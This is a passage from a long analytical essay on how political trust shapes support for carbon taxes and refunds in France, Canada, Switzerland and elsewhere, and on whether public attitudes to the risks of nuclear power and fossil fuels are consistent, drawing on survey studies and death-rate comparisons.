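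Questions about fairness and effectiveness concern the policy itself, and calling a tax fair is close to saying that one approves of it. Some of the 0.65 correlation between perceived fairness and support may therefore reflect a general liking for the tax that influences both answers, much as a general feeling seems to influence many answers about nuclear power. Trust questions, by contrast, are usually about politicians in general. Trust in the bodies that carry policies out, such as the civil service and the courts, had a correlation of 0.43 with support, compared with 0.21 for trust in parties and governments. People seem to care more about who will administer a tax than about who proposed it.

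The link between trust and support also varied widely by region, from 0.19 in Europe to more than 0.5 in Asia and Oceania. Almost two-thirds of the data came from Europe, so the overall figure mostly reflects Europe. Africa and India contributed one study each, and South America none.

### Political trust and the price of petrol

Averages over many policies could hide a strong effect of trust on support for one kind of policy, most obviously taxes, because taxpayers hand over money first and then rely on the government for what follows. Umeå University's *Political distrust a major barrier to climate action* describes a study of 23 European countries by the sociologists Malcolm Fairbrother, Ingemar Johansson Sevä and Joakim Kulin. Three-quarters of Europeans believed in climate change and its dangers, but only about a third supported higher taxes on fossil fuels. People in high-trust countries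 such as Sweden were more open to these taxes, while in low-trust countries such as Poland and Spain even those who believed in climate change did not support raising them.

Trust in politicians also varied much more between countries than belief in climate change did, so it is a better candidate for explaining why some countries accept fuel taxes and others do not. Countries also differ in other ways, such as wages, public transport and how far people have to drive. Several other studies, including Smith and Mayer's 2018 study of 35 countries, link distrust of politicians and public institutions to weaker support for environmental taxes.

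Those studies left it unclear why distrust should matter. Fairbrother, Johansson Sevä and Kulin (2025), in *How do Europeans want to fight climate change?*, proposed that people who distrust politicians expect any policy to cost more than it is worth. To test this, they had the polling firm YouGov survey 6,119 people in Sweden, Spain, Germany and Poland in 2021 about 16 policies, including taxes, bans, subsidies and efficiency rules. Each person read one randomly chosen version of each policy, and some versions drew attention to the cost, for instance by adding a reminder about higher prices to a rule on efficient buildings.

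Support was about a third of a point lower on a seven-point scale for policy versions that mentioned costs. Mentioning costs barely reduced support among people with high trust in politicians, but clearly reduced it among people with low trust. When costs were not mentioned, trust made little difference. Participants were randomly assigned to read about the costs, so the researchers can be confident that the reminder caused the drop. Trust was not randomly assigned, so distrustful people may have reacted more strongly for a related reason, such as having less money to spare, although the result held after accounting for age, education and political outlook.

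A fossil fuel tax was an exception, though one consistent with the theory. It was unpopular when described plainly, but when the question promised to offset the cost elsewhere, support rose noticeably and the gap between trusting and distrustful people narrowed. Respondents had apparently assumed that the cost of a new tax would not be offset. For the other policies, the plain question overstated support because people had not thought about the cost until it was mentioned.

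The same survey provides a small test of the idea that trust moves people toward the positions of those they trust. In Poland, the nationalist government of the time was resisting European climate rules, and Poles who trusted politicians were less supportive of some climate policies. Across the four countries, people with more political trust were also less keen on new nuclear power stations, and the researchers saw no obvious reason for this.

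### A refund that most French people did not believe in

France's carbon tax began at €7 per tonne of carbon dioxide in 2014, reached €44.60 in 2018 and was due to reach €86.20 by 2022. Most of the growing revenue went into the general budget. In November 2018 protesters in yellow vests began blocking roundabouts over the price of fuel, and the government abandoned the planned increases.

Economists proposed to address the complaint about cost by returning the tax revenue in equal shares. Rich households burn more fuel, so they would pay more in tax than they got back, while most poorer ones would gain. In *Yellow Vests, Carbon Tax Aversion, and Biased Beliefs*, Douenne and Fabre (2020) surveyed a representative sample of 3,002 people in France about such a scheme in February and March 2019. The carbon tax would rise by €50 a tonne, adding about 11 cents to a litre of petrol, and every adult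 would receive €110 a year. Only 10% of respondents approved, and 70% disapproved.

Using official data on household spending, Douenne and Fabre calculated that 70% of households would gain money from the policy, but only 14% of respondents thought that theirs would. 17% thought that the policy would reduce pollution and fight climate change, and about a fifth thought, correctly, that it would help poorer households.

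The researchers then tried to correct people's mistakes. They used answers about each household's heating, home and car to tell people whether a household like theirs would gain or lose, and added that such estimates were right five times out of six. Of the people who had expected to lose and learned they would probably gain, 12% changed their minds. Of those who had expected to gain and learned they would probably lose, 82% did, though that group contained only a few dozen people.

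The sceptics could have had good private reasons to doubt the estimate, such as a leaky house that it did not take into account. Douenne and Fabre checked this in their *Online Appendix* by looking only at households with a gain or loss so large that the estimate was almost certain to be right. Only 11% of the pessimists in that group accepted that they would gain.

Distrust alone could produce this lopsided reaction, even in someone who reasons well. Suppose a person thinks they are equally likely to gain or lose, and an honest estimate is right five times out of six. If they trust the source completely, "you would gain" raises the chance of a gain from 50% to 83%, and "you would lose" lowers it to 17%. Now suppose they think the source is equally likely to be honest or to tell everybody they would gain. "You would gain" then raises the chance to only 61%, because a dishonest source would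 say it too, but "you would lose" still lowers it to 17%, because only an honest source would say that. These figures are illustrative, but the researchers did present the scheme as one the government was studying, so any distrust of the government would affect the answers.

Other explanations are just as consistent with the results. People may give too much weight to what they know about their own bills, or prepare for the worst when a gain is uncertain. Some may also reason towards the conclusion they want. Supporters of the protests and people who had already rejected the reform were less likely to revise a mistaken belief. Distrust could still explain this, since the protesters distrusted the government more than most people did. But approving of the reform made a bigger difference to how well people used the new information if they were highly educated, which the researchers took as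 a sign that people were using their reasoning skills to defend a position. The published article, *Yellow vests, pessimistic beliefs, and carbon tax aversion* (2022), calls the reaction "consistent with distrust, uncertainty, or motivated reasoning".

Douenne and Fabre tested whether mistaken beliefs caused opposition to the tax-and-refund scheme or whether opponents adopted them as excuses. They offered people versions in which only adults below a certain income got the refund, and varied the cut-off at random, so two people with the same income could differ in whether they qualified. To estimate the effect of believing that one would not lose, they divided the effect of qualifying on acceptance by its effect on that belief. Holding the belief raised acceptance by about 50 percentage points. Believing that the tax would cut emissions raised it by about 40.

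From this they estimated that as many as 90% would approve if all mistaken beliefs were corrected. That estimate should be treated with caution because it applies to everyone an effect they measured in the minority who could be persuaded. People who change their minds about a refund after reading a paragraph may well be easier to persuade in general.

*Opinions des Français sur les politiques climatiques* (2019), a French-language paper from the same survey, attributes the 10% approval to great distrust of the measure. The survey is better evidence of distrust of the measure than of distrust of the government. Still, the French had some reason to distrust the government, since a carbon tax had risen sixfold while the state kept most of the proceeds. People who doubted that the revenue from the next one would be returned to them were judging the government on its past performance.

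### Canada and Switzerland pay the money back

People should find a carbon tax refund easier to believe in when they receive it than when it is only proposed. *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support* examines the only two countries that had such refunds at the time. Canada's federal government introduced its carbon tax in April 2019, in provinces without an adequate carbon price of their own, and returned the revenue through an income tax credit. About 80% of households got back more than they paid in carbon tax. The researchers interviewed the same Canadians up to five times between February 2019 and May 2020, before and after the first refunds.

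| | Ontario | Saskatchewan |
|---|---|---|
| Knew they had received a refund | 55% | 75% |
| Average refund, as people guessed it | C$149 | C$268 |
| Average refund in fact | C$217 | C$444 |

On average, people in Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta guessed that they had received between C$54 and C$83, although they had received nothing. In Ontario, support for carbon pricing ended within two percentage points of where it began. In Saskatchewan, it rose by five points, but only to 32%. Party loyalty mattered far more. In Saskatchewan, 81% of Liberal supporters backed the policy, which a Liberal government had introduced, compared with 13% of Conservative supporters.

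People might have been unenthusiastic because they did not know about the refund, so the researchers showed half of a group of 605 people a mock-up of their own tax return with the correct sum. Support did not change, but people who learned what they had received became more likely to think it did not cover what they paid in tax. This shift was concentrated among Conservative supporters. People can read the refund off a form, but the tax is spread over hundreds of purchases and nobody sends them a bill for the total, so someone who learns they got C$400 back still does not know whether they paid C$300 or C$600.

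Switzerland had been paying carbon tax refunds since 2008 as a discount on health insurance, worth 5.35 francs a month per person in 2019. More than a decade after the refunds began, only 12% of 1,050 respondents knew that the public got the money back, and 85% did not know about the discount. When the researchers asked half of them to fetch their insurance papers and pointed out the sum, support for the existing tax rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but support for raising it did not change. In June 2021 Swiss voters narrowly rejected a climate law that would have increased both the tax and the refund.

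Swiss and Canadian people therefore reacted differently to the same kind of information, most likely because of the political climate. The Swiss tax was old and few people were arguing about it, whereas Canadians learned about theirs during a fight between the federal government, several provinces and two national parties. The comparison is loose, since the schemes, sums and questions all differed.

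Canada later made its carbon tax refund much easier to see by paying it directly into bank accounts every three months from 2022 and renaming it the Canada Carbon Rebate in 2024. The Conservatives still campaigned to abolish the tax, and official figures helped their case. The Parliamentary Budget Officer, an independent official who checks government costings, had calculated that most households would be worse off once the tax's effect on the wider economy was counted. In 2024 the office admitted that it had mistakenly included the effects of a separate charge on industry. Few voters could have judged that dispute for themselves. In April 2025 a new Liberal prime minister, Mark Carney, cut the consumer tax to zero.

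### Can a well-designed policy do without trust?

Fairbrother (2019), in *When will people pay to pollute?*, tested several tax designs on people in Britain. Promising to spend the revenue on the environment made them no more willing to pay. Promising to cut other taxes made them much more willing, but political distrust seemed to undo much of the gain. This does not fit easily with the later four-country survey, where an offset narrowed the gap between trusting and distrustful people. The wording may account for some of the difference. If a question presents the offset as a settled part of the policy, respondents can take it as given, but if it sounds like a politician's promise, they have to decide whether to believe it.

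A government can make a promise to refund carbon tax revenue more believable by sending the first refunds before the tax begins. People must still trust that the payments will continue, and Austria shows why some might doubt it. In 2022 it introduced a carbon price with a yearly payment to residents. In 2025 a new government that was short of money ended the payment but kept the carbon price.

Some policies let people check the result. Stockholm ran its congestion charge as a trial for seven months in 2006. Most residents had opposed it beforehand, but traffic into the centre fell by about a fifth, and in a referendum that September a narrow majority voted to keep it. Drivers could see the emptier streets, so they did not need to believe a forecast. But nobody can see the warming that a carbon tax prevents, and oil companies have made that benefit harder to believe by advertising doubt about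 climate science. A government can at most tie the tax to something visible, such as a new bus line, and the British experiments suggest that a general promise of green spending is not enough.

Governments can also get around distrust by avoiding taxes. In the four-country survey, three of the four most popular policies were rules on vehicle efficiency, building efficiency and clean electricity. Economists generally think that taxes cut emissions more cheaply, so the public may pay more for the policies it prefers. Fairbrother and colleagues advise politicians to consider policies whose costs are less visible, while being honest about those costs. These recommendations conflict, since rules are popular partly because people do not notice what they cost, and they lose support once someone points it out. In 2023 Germany's government proposed a law to phase out new oil and gas boilers, then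 weakened it after an outcry over the cost of replacing existing boilers.

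## What consistent attitudes to nuclear and fossil fuel risks would require

In April 2023, Germany closed its last three nuclear reactors and kept burning coal. Critics called this inconsistent for a country that worries about the climate, and people make the same complaint about people who fear both global warming and nuclear reactors. "Inconsistent" can mean at least four things here, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

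### Four meanings of consistency

Consistency could mean measuring harm from nuclear power and fossil fuels in the same way. Someone is inconsistent if they say that only the number of deaths matters but prefer a coal plant they expect to kill 200 people to a reactor they expect to kill one. A survey in which people call nuclear power the bigger risk does not show this inconsistency, because they may not mean deaths by "risk". *The Psychology of Risk* (Slovic, 2010) reports that in 1977 lay people ranked nuclear power the riskiest of thirty activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. But when researchers asked lay people to estimate yearly deaths, their answers were fairly close to the technical estimates, so they were ranking something other than deaths. To show inconsistency, researchers would have to ask people which harms they care about, give them figures for those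 harms, and see whether their choices follow.

Consistency can also mean holding both industries to the same standards of honesty and competence. An experimenter could describe the same falsified records at either a nuclear plant or an oil refinery and compare how readers react. White and Eiser did something like this with the nuclear and pharmaceutical industries. The results are easy to misread because people start with different opinions of each industry. Suppose they think a nuclear operator is 80% likely to be careful and a refinery operator 50% likely. If a cover-up cuts the odds to a tenth, as in the earlier example of the resident, 80% falls to 29% and 50% falls to 9%. Trust in the nuclear operator drops 51 points and trust in the refinery operator only 41, although people have judged both by the same standard. People may also reasonably tolerate fewer mistakes at a reactor, where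 a mistake could do more damage. Excusing a lie by one industry that they would condemn in the other is harder to defend.

Consistency can also mean supporting policies that fit one's goals. A person who fears climate change and opposes reactors is consistent in this sense if they want wind and solar power instead, but not if the electricity supply they prefer would emit more carbon dioxide than one with reactors and they have no other reason that outweighs the difference. Researchers could check by asking people to design a whole electricity supply, as Jones and colleagues did in Sheffield, and calculating its emissions. The same exercise would also identify people who praise reactors for protecting the climate but oppose wind farms, carbon taxes and every other way of cutting emissions.

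Finally, people's answers should stay the same when a pollster rewords a question without changing its meaning. Pollsters can test this by giving each wording to a random half of a sample. "One death every 33 years" and "about three deaths a century" mean the same thing, so they should get the same response. Adding "to help tackle climate change" to a question about reactors gives people a new reason to say yes, so changing their answer may be sensible. Slovic describes an experiment by Melissa Finucane and colleagues that comes closer to showing inconsistency. Information about the benefits of nuclear power lowered people's perceived risk, though they had learned nothing about its dangers. People whose answers change this easily may not have a settled attitude to test for consistency.

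### Deaths from the same amount of electricity

A common measure of harm is the number of deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour (one billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity. Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* gives the most widely quoted figures. The table applies them to a region that uses 10 terawatt-hours a year, about as much as 1.5 million people in the European Union use and roughly what one large reactor produces.

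| Source of the electricity | Deaths per terawatt-hour | Deaths a year from 10 terawatt-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 24.62 | 246 |
| Oil | 18.43 | 184 |
| Gas | 2.82 | 28 |
| Nuclear, counting 433 deaths from Chernobyl | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| Nuclear, counting 60,000 deaths from Chernobyl | 0.58 | 6 |

Our World in Data calculates the first nuclear figure by adding 433 deaths from Chernobyl to 2,314 from Fukushima and dividing the total by the 96,876 terawatt-hours that reactors produced from 1965 to 2021. Its article *What was the death toll from Chernobyl and Fukushima?* explains both tolls. The Chernobyl toll consists of 30 people who died in the accident or the following weeks, 19 emergency workers who died later of various causes, and up to 384 people who may die of thyroid cancer because they consumed contaminated milk or food as children. At Fukushima, the Japanese government has linked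 one worker's death from lung cancer to radiation and 2,313 deaths to the strain of evacuation.

The 433 deaths do not include cancers that very small doses of radiation may have caused across Europe. Researchers who include them usually assume that risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe level, so that tiny doses to hundreds of millions of people cause a predictable number of cancers. On that assumption, Fairlie and Sumner (2006), in *The Other Report on Chernobyl (TORCH)*, estimated 30,000 to 60,000 deaths worldwide. They put the world's total dose at 600,000 person-sieverts (the sum of everybody's individual doses). A 5% chance of fatal cancer per sievert gives 30,000 deaths, and a 10% chance gives 60,000. Rebecca Harms, a Green member of the European Parliament, commissioned and paid for the report, with support from two foundations.

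Other estimates that make the same assumption are lower. *The Cancer Burden from Chernobyl in Europe* (2018), a briefing from IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer agency, predicts about 16,000 deaths in Europe by 2065, with a range of 6,700 to 38,000. *How Many Cancers Did Chernobyl Really Cause?* (Gronlund, 2011), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, estimates 27,000 worldwide, and Fairlie later estimated 40,000. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation, by contrast, expects no health effects in the general population. Counting deaths cannot show which estimate is right, because the deaths IARC predicts are only about 0.01% of cancer deaths in Europe, too few to stand out in national statistics.

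The last row of the table uses the top of Fairlie and Sumner's range and all the electricity that reactors had produced by the end of 2025. World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026), from the industry's international body, gives 2,667 terawatt-hours for 2024 and 2,702 for 2025. Adding these and slightly lower figures for 2022 and 2023 brings the total to about 107,000, and the calculation is then:

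(60,000 + 2,314) ÷ 107,000 ≈ 0.58 deaths per terawatt-hour

That is about a fifth of the figure for gas and a fortieth of the figure for coal. Greenpeace has suggested a toll of up to 200,000, which would mean about 19 deaths a year in the example region, still fewer than from gas. A book published in English in 2009 claimed 985,000 deaths, which would mean about 92 a year, more than from gas but well under half the figure for coal. Four of the five academic reviews of that book described it as badly flawed.

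The higher nuclear figure is in one way the fairer one to compare with coal. Researchers estimate deaths from coal smoke by multiplying exposure by risk, much as Fairlie and Sumner did for fallout, because they cannot identify the individual victims. Someone who counts predicted deaths from smoke should count predicted deaths from fallout too, although the evidence that ordinary levels of air pollution kill people is much stronger than the evidence about very low doses of radiation.

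As of May 2026, the fossil fuel figures in Our World in Data's *Death rates per unit of electricity production* (2020) still relied on a 2007 article in *The Lancet* by Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson, who studied European power stations. Plants in many other countries have weaker pollution controls and stand closer to cities, and later research has found air pollution more harmful than scientists thought in 2007. Applying the 2007 rates to the world's fossil-fuelled electricity gives about 280,000 deaths a year, while newer research implies 1.1 to 2.55 million. Our World in Data concludes that the true global rates could be four to nine times higher, or 93 to 224 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal. The 2007 rates may be too high for Europe, where power stations now emit much less sulphur than they did when Markandya and Wilkinson collected their data.

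None of the figures include climate damage. Coal emits more than a hundred times as much greenhouse gas per unit of electricity as nuclear power, so counting deaths from heatwaves, floods and failed harvests would widen the gap. The figures also leave out illness from the mining of uranium, coal and metals.

### What closing reactors cost

The effect of closing reactors depends on what replaces them, which industry-wide averages do not show. After the Fukushima accident, Germany immediately closed eight of its 17 reactors. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated what would have happened if Germany had kept them running. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly records from individual power stations to predict each station's output under given conditions, then compared its predictions with and without the closed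 reactors. Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear output. They then estimated the extra pollution from burning more coal and the extra deaths from that pollution.

An earlier version of the study, quoted in *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, estimated the toll at 1,100 deaths a year and the total cost at about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from those deaths. The published article lowered the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion, so 1,100 may be too high. It is still plausible, because at 24.62 deaths per terawatt-hour, 1,100 deaths correspond to about 45 terawatt-hours of coal power, less than the roughly 64 terawatt-hours by which German nuclear output fell between 2010 and 2017.

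The result depends on assumptions about what Germany would otherwise have done. A 2002 law had already committed the country to phasing out nuclear power, and the government had extended the reactors' lives only a few months before Fukushima. The 2011 decision was a much smaller change from the 2002 plan than from the extended schedule. Jarvis and colleagues also assume that wind and solar power would have grown just as fast if the reactors had stayed open. If the closures sped up that growth, the phase-out caused fewer deaths than they estimate.

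Closing reactors also removes the chance of an accident, but Jarvis and colleagues argue that policymakers would have to overestimate that danger greatly for the benefits to exceed the costs. A rough calculation supports them. The world's reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, with two accidents of the highest severity, or one per 10,000 reactor-years. At that rate, eight reactors have a 0.08% chance of such an accident each year. Suppose an accident would cost €200 billion, somewhat more than the Japanese government's estimate for Fukushima. Closing the eight reactors then avoids an average loss of €160 million a year, at a cost of at least €3 billion a year. The danger would have to be nearly twenty times greater for the two to balance. Germany is densely populated, so an accident there could cost far more than Fukushima did, but even at €2 trillion the average loss avoided would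 be €1.6 billion a year, about half the lowest estimate of the phase-out's cost.

When Japan's reactors stopped, power companies burned imported fossil fuels instead, and electricity prices rose, by more in some regions than in others. In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) found that households used less energy and that more people died during very cold weather where prices had risen, presumably because they heated their homes less. They estimated about 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities with 28% of the population.

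*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, concluded that the shutdown had killed more people than the accident itself. The abstract of the published article drops this claim, which depends on extending the result from the 21 cities to the whole country. In a research brief, Neidell and colleagues count 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation, 1,362 in all, slightly more than they found in the cities. Scaling up the city figure gives about 4,600 deaths nationally, more than even the government's later total of 2,313 evacuation deaths. But many homes in the colder north use kerosene heaters, so the price of electricity may matter less there. Imported fuel also became more expensive for reasons unrelated to the shutdown, and the government had asked everyone to save power.

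The shutdown also had a benefit that neither version could include. In 2011 nobody knew how many other Japanese plants might face larger earthquakes or waves than their operators had estimated, and Chubu Electric's conduct at Hamaoka has since shown that an operator's assurances were not enough. Some pause for inspection was therefore reasonable, even if more people died as a result. It is harder to justify keeping plants closed for years after inspectors could have cleared them.

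Both studies concern decisions by governments, so they are weak evidence of whether the public was consistent. A German who supported the phase-out mainly to save lives, knowing that coal would fill the gap, was measuring harm differently for the two energy sources. Someone who expected wind farms to fill the gap was mistaken about what would happen, but not inconsistent.

### Should every death count equally?

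The argument for treating nuclear and fossil fuel risks equally is that deaths matter equally, whatever causes them. A government with €10 million to spend might prevent one death by adding safety equipment to a reactor or ten by fitting filters to coal plants. If it chooses the reactor because voters fear radiation, nine more people die. Slovic cites a 1995 study by Tammy Tengs and colleagues that found large differences in what the United States spends to prolong lives. In 1993 Stephen Breyer, who later joined the US Supreme Court, proposed that a small group of civil servants should make safety rules consistent across hazards.

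Slovic replies that counting deaths already involves a judgment about what matters. Between 1950 and 1970, American coal mines became much safer measured by deaths per ton of coal, but slightly more dangerous measured by deaths per employee. A government that needs coal will prefer the first measure, and a miners' union the second. Counting all deaths equally also ignores whether people chose a risk and profited from it or had it forced on them. Counting lost years of life instead would give more weight to the deaths of young people. That might narrow the gap between coal and nuclear power somewhat, since air pollution mostly kills older people, although many of those who died after the Fukushima evacuation were old too.

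Both sides can accept that some deaths deserve more weight than others, as long as people say how much more. Based on the death rates above, and counting 433 deaths from Chernobyl, someone who objects to nuclear power purely because of the people it kills would have to consider a nuclear death about 100 times as bad as a death from gas and about 870 times as bad as a death from coal. If Chernobyl caused 60,000 deaths, the figures are about 5 and 42. Counting an imposed and dreaded death as five times as bad as another can be defended, but counting it as 870 times as bad is very difficult to defend.

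### Reasons to treat nuclear power differently

Most objections to nuclear power do not depend on the number of deaths. The most familiar is that a single accident can be catastrophic. People reasonably pay more than their average loss to insure against ruin, and losing a whole town at once destroys things that the same number of scattered deaths would not. Slovic adds that even a small mishap can do great economic and social damage if people take it as a warning of worse to come, so it may be worth spending more to prevent one than its direct harm alone would justify.

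Burning fossil fuels also risks catastrophe, since warming could melt ice sheets and flood coastal cities. Someone who rejects reactors because an accident could be catastrophic should also be wary of large dams. The failure of the Banqiao dam in China in 1975 killed about 171,000 people, nearly three times Fairlie and Sumner's highest estimate for Chernobyl. The Banqiao failure accounts for almost all of hydropower's rate of 1.3 deaths per terawatt-hour.

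Deaths per terawatt-hour also do not measure the loss of land and homes. More than 160,000 people left the area around Fukushima. *The Other Report on Chernobyl (TORCH)* calculates that the 1986 accident left 40% of Europe's surface with more than 4,000 becquerels of caesium-137 per square metre, though only 2.3% had ten times that level. Twenty years later, Britain still restricted the sale of sheep from 374 farms. Fossil fuels also cause these losses. German companies have moved more than 100,000 people to make way for open-cast coal mines, and rising seas will displace many more. A mining company gives notice and pays compensation, but people who live near a failing reactor may have only hours to leave.

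Spent nuclear fuel stays dangerous for more than 100,000 years, so people who will never use the electricity inherit the risk. They also inherit the risk from carbon dioxide, some of which will still be in the air thousands of years from now. But spent fuel takes up little space, and engineers can store it in one guarded place. Anyone who opposes nuclear power out of concern for future generations therefore has more reason, on the same grounds, to oppose coal.

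Lack of consent is another objection that applies to both nuclear power and fossil fuels. Few people choose to live with the risk of a meltdown, but nobody downwind of a coal plant chose its smoke, and people in low-lying countries have had no say in how much coal others burn. Because a reactor or waste store occupies one site, a government can at least ask the people who live there for consent, as Sweden does, whereas no government could ask everyone a coal plant affects.

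Nuclear power's link with weapons has no real equivalent among fossil fuels. Plants that enrich uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, and reactors produce plutonium. This is a strong objection to nuclear power where a government wants its own enrichment plant and has hostile neighbours, but a weak one in Britain and France, which already have nuclear weapons, and in countries that import their fuel under international inspection.

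Someone can believe that new reactors are safe and still oppose them because of their cost. New reactors in Europe and the United States have often run years late and billions over budget. This objection is much weaker against a reactor that is already running, because its owners have spent most of the money.

Some people reject the comparison because they distrust the official figures, and they have some grounds. The Soviet government took days to admit that the Chernobyl accident had happened. In 2005 the International Atomic Energy Agency announced in a press release that up to 4,000 people could eventually die, but Fairlie and Sumner point out that the report behind it implied nearly 9,000. Bryn Mawr College's *Conflicting Casualties*, a project that compares published death tolls, suggests that government backing and ties to nuclear power have probably influenced those figures.

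Distrust alone cannot reverse the ranking. Nuclear power would be as deadly as gas only if Chernobyl had killed about 300,000 people, and as deadly as coal only if it had killed about 2.6 million. Anyone who doubts the nuclear industry's figures should also doubt oil companies' reassurances, given what Exxon and Mobil told newspaper readers. Distrust is a better objection when it concerns future accidents. A critic can accept every past death toll and still doubt that the next accident is as unlikely as operators claim, and at Hamaoka that doubt would have been justified.

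The low cost of renewable energy is perhaps the best reason for someone who fears climate change to oppose new reactors. *2024 record nuclear power output irrelevant to global energy landscape* (2025), an article in the solar trade publication pv magazine, quotes an estimate that the cost of battery storage fell by 40% in a year, which makes it easier to use solar power after dark. Opposing reactors is consistent with wanting to limit climate change if a person thinks governments would cut emissions faster by spending the same money on solar panels and batteries, even if that person is wrong about the costs.

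That reasoning also counts against fossil fuels. According to an International Energy Agency forecast in ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026), renewables and nuclear power will supply half of the world's electricity by 2030, up from 42% now. Nearly all the rest will still come from coal, gas and oil. While those plants are running, a new wind farm can replace either a reactor or a coal plant, and replacing the coal plant prevents far more deaths and emissions. Cheap renewables are therefore a good reason not to build a reactor but a poor reason to close a sound one early.

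## Whether people's attitudes to nuclear power and climate change fit together

Nuclear reactors emit very little carbon dioxide, so people who worry about climate change have a reason to favor them. In most European surveys, however, people who worry more about climate change like nuclear power less. They may be contradicting themselves, or they may want to cut emissions in some other way.

### The same people's views of both hazards

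The ratings that Pauer and colleagues collected allow a direct comparison. All scores run from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | Climate change | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 6.02 | 4.57 |
| Confidence in the authorities | 2.64 | 3.85 |
| How much people felt they knew | 5.45 | 4.11 |
| Personal control (4 = as much as they wanted) | 2.01 | 2.10 |
| How often they encountered it | 5.01 | 1.89 |

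Of the 33 hazards, climate change ranked first for perceived risk and last for confidence, while nuclear power ranked seventh for risk and eighteenth for confidence. Participants' risk ratings varied more for nuclear power (standard deviation 1.91) than for climate change (1.39).

Almost two-thirds of this young, largely student sample were women. In American polls, women are much warier of nuclear power than men, so a representative sample might have rated reactors as less risky.

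An older British survey with a better sample found a similar pattern. *Public Perceptions of Nuclear Power, Climate Change and Energy Options in Britain* (Poortinga, Pidgeon and Lorenzoni, 2006) reports interviews with 1,491 people in their homes in autumn 2005. Of these, 82% were concerned about climate change and 58% about nuclear power. A third felt confident that the government adequately regulated nuclear power, but only 14% that it adequately tackled climate change. Even so, 35% agreed that nuclear power posed greater risks than climate change.

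### Do people who worry about the climate support reactors?

Researchers have to compare individuals to learn whether the people most afraid of climate change are also the most afraid of reactors, because averages cannot show this. *Public perceptions of energy choices* (Spence, Poortinga and colleagues, 2010) used a large British survey and found that people concerned about climate change tended to rate renewable energy highly and nuclear power poorly.

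Sonnberger, Ruddat and colleagues (2021), in *Climate concerned but anti-nuclear*, tested whether the same is true in countries with very different energy systems. In June 2016 they surveyed 4,048 people in France, Britain, Germany and Norway. Reactors produced 78% of France's electricity and 21% of Britain's. Germany was closing its reactors, and Norway had never had a nuclear power station. The researchers combined answers about the climate into an index of concern. In all four countries, people who scored higher on the index tended to view nuclear power more negatively than people of similar politics, gender, age and education who scored lower.

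A much larger survey from the same year covered 27,521 people in 14 Western European countries and also asked about energy security, including worries about power cuts and dependence on imports. Christoph Arndt (2023) used it in *Climate change vs energy security* and found that people worried about the climate preferred solar and wind power to both nuclear power and fossil fuels, while people worried about energy security preferred coal, gas and nuclear power to renewables. Many Europeans therefore seemed to group nuclear power with coal and gas as dependable, rather than with wind and solar as clean.

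*The outlooks of nuclear energy in society* (2024), a review of 82 articles published since 2011, came to the same general conclusion, though it found differences between countries. Support for nuclear power usually decreases with concern about the climate and increases with concern about energy security. But people who think reactors would help to limit climate change are more open to them.

The European surveys by Sonnberger's team and Arndt date from 2016, six years before Russia's invasion of Ukraine made gas scarce and expensive in Europe. The link between climate worry and dislike of reactors may be weaker now.

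### Accepting reactors for the sake of the climate

In 2002 British researchers asked focus groups to discuss climate change, then radioactive waste, and finally whether it was worth risking more of one to avoid the other. Participants became less hostile to nuclear power. Many resisted the idea that they had to choose, but many also reached what the researchers called "reluctant acceptance", usually after some debate.

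In *Climate change or nuclear power-No thanks!*, Pidgeon, Lorenzoni and Poortinga (2008) analysed the 2005 survey, which tested how common this attitude was. In March 2013, Poortinga, Pidgeon and colleagues asked a new sample of 961 people many of the same questions, and reported the results in *Public Attitudes to Nuclear Power and Climate Change in Britain* (2014).

| What respondents said | 2005 | 2013 |
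|---|---|---|
| They support nuclear power overall | 26% | 32% |
| They support building new stations to replace old ones (wording differed slightly) | 33% | 42% |
| They would accept new stations if these helped to tackle climate change | 54% | 47% |
| They would accept new stations if these improved energy security | not asked | 52% |
| They would support new stations if these were safer | 53% | 55% |

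In 2005, 54% of people supported building nuclear stations when the question mentioned climate change, 21 points more than the 33% who supported replacing old stations. Comparing the 54% with the 26% who picked "I support nuclear power" would exaggerate the effect, because that question was not about building and let people say they were unsure, as 32% did. The promise of safer stations added about as much support as the mention of climate change, so people may be more willing to accept a reactor when they are promised something good in return.

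People may also accept reactors on the condition that they help the climate without believing that they do. Only 37% of the 2005 sample agreed that nuclear power could help to prevent climate change, and 36% disagreed. So at most 37% can have both accepted new stations on that condition and believed that it was met, which is close to the 33% who supported replacing the old stations unconditionally.

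By 2013, support for new stations was only five points higher when people were asked to accept them on the condition that they would help protect the climate. Support without the condition had risen, while belief in climate change had weakened. The share of respondents who said that the world's climate was not changing rose from 4% in 2005 to 19% in 2013, and people who doubt that it is changing have no reason to accept a reactor to protect it.

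The 2005 survey also included an experiment. Interviewers told 812 respondents that nuclear stations emit no carbon dioxide when generating electricity, and that a country could also cut emissions through efficiency and renewable energy. The other 679 heard neither argument. Both groups were then asked whether they agreed with twelve statements. Among those who had heard the arguments, 44% agreed that it was better to accept nuclear power than to live with the consequences of climate change, compared with 38% of the others. The two groups were almost equally willing to accept new nuclear stations to help tackle climate change, at 55% and 53%.

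Only two of the twelve differences were statistically significant, and with twelve comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one about half the time. Both groups read statements that mentioned the climate, so the experiment cannot show how mentioning it affects people's answers.

*Nuclear power, climate change and energy security* (Corner, Venables and colleagues, 2011) reports a survey of 1,822 Britons that found the pattern Bearth and Siegrist describe. People worried about climate change were less likely to favour nuclear power when asked a plain question, but more likely to support it when the question allowed for reluctance.

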